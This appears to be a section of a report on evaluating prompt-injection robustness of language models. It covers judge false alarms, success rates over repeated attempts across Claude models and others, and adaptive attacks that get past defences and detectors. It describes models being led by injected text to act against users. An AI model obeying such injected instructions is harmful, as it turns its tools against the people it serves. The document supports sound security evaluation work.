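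Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its replies as successes, and these errors are independent, the judge will report at least one success for about 39% of requests after 50 attempts at each, and for 98% after 392. Some of the 83% in the experiment with plain requests may be false alarms.

An automated attack can also learn to fool the judge instead of the model. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their program at first got high scores from repetitive text that exploited a known habit of language models and revealed little about the defence, so they checked all their reported successes by hand. An imperfect judge can make the measured success rate too high or too low, whereas with an image classifier it can only be too low, because every success is real.

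Some test requests may not ask for anything forbidden. The evaluation by Chu and colleagues included ten requests about political activity that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined them and found that answering one would clearly break the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model could do something. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe. Comparing success rates between topics has a similar weakness, because the requests on one topic may be easier to get answered than those on another.

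### Success by number of attempts

Some developers and testing firms now report how the success rate of prompt injection grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic does this in its system cards, the reports that accompany new Claude models. The table gives four examples. The last column shows what the formula for repeated attempts would predict if every scenario had the same chance of success.

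| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

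The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat, and the last two from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the rows do not show a trend across the models.

Every measured rate is below the prediction. Rounding explains part of the gap for the last two models, but not for the first two. The rates probably fall short because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, as in setting A above. Applying the formula to a single-attempt rate therefore predicts too many successes, so the rate cannot replace a test with many attempts.

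Anthropic introduced the newer benchmark in 2026, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 relied partly on it. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, so the company trained a model to search for new attacks.

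The ranking of the models depends on the test. The table shows results on the newer benchmark beside success rates from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which come from a test of models that control a web browser. The browser figures are for models that reason at length before acting and have no additional safeguards.

| Model | Newer benchmark, within 15 attempts | Browser test |
|---|---|---|
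| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 was the weakest of the four models on the benchmark but the strongest in the browser. The effect of long reasoning also varied by model. Without it, the browser rate fell from 31.5% to 17.8% for Opus 4.8 but rose from 3.70% to 4.30% for Opus 5.

Safeguards outside the model, such as filters, also change the attack's success rate. For Opus 4.6, they lowered the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In a constrained coding environment, 200 attempts on the older Opus 4.6 had all failed. This difference would show that Opus 4.8 is weaker only if the attacks and tasks were the same.

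The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own software, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of those that users meet, this result would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That margin accounts only for sampling error, not for attackers who are more skilled or persistent than the ones in the test.

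Outside testers have begun to publish similar figures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a public comparison by Gray Swan, which pays for the evaluations itself. Testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these as 15 different attacks, which is a harder test than sending one attack 15 times.

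These reports are more informative than a single success rate, and a gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is too large to come from small differences in method. But the set of 1,130 attacks is fixed, so if none of them suits a new model, more attempts will not reveal what an attack designed for that model could do.

### Unlimited attackers and limited ones

Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluator should not limit the attacker's computing power, following the custom in security research of assuming an attacker with ample resources. With a limit, a defence may look strong only because the evaluator ran out of time or money. They ask whether a defence works, and state that they did not study how hard each one is to break.

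They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can carry out, whereas a determined attacker can rent a cluster of processors for a day to search for a text that gets past a language model's defence. An attacker who finds one can also reuse or share it, so many people may benefit from one person's search.

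The argument is strongest when a developer claims that no attack works, because one verified success disproves that claim, however much effort it took. It is weaker when someone has to choose between two imperfect systems. If replies are random and every request has some chance of success, an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed against both systems. If the chance per attempt is 1% on one system and 0.01% on the other, half of all attackers would succeed within about 69 attempts on the first, but would need about 6,900 on the second. An unlimited test would give both systems a success rate of 100%, even though the second takes about a hundred times as many attempts to break.

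That difference can matter in practice, because someone who hides instructions in an email may get only a few chances before the recipient notices, while someone who attacks a model on their own computer can try millions of times. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, even though their attacks got past every detector they tested. Evaluators can show that benefit only if they also report results for attackers with limited resources.

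However, an attacker's effort is hard to measure in one unit. A program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person needs to write one, so counting attempts favors people, while counting hours may favor programs. Both could be converted to money, but the total would depend on wages and the price of computing. An attacker's information matters too, as the two results for MELON show. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states the number of attempts, what the attacker knew and could observe, and how the judge decided.

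A curve of success against effort shows what a weak attacker can do and how far a strong one got, so it can serve both purposes. But it can't show that a stronger attack would fail. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, yet human participants succeeded in all the scenarios where it had failed.
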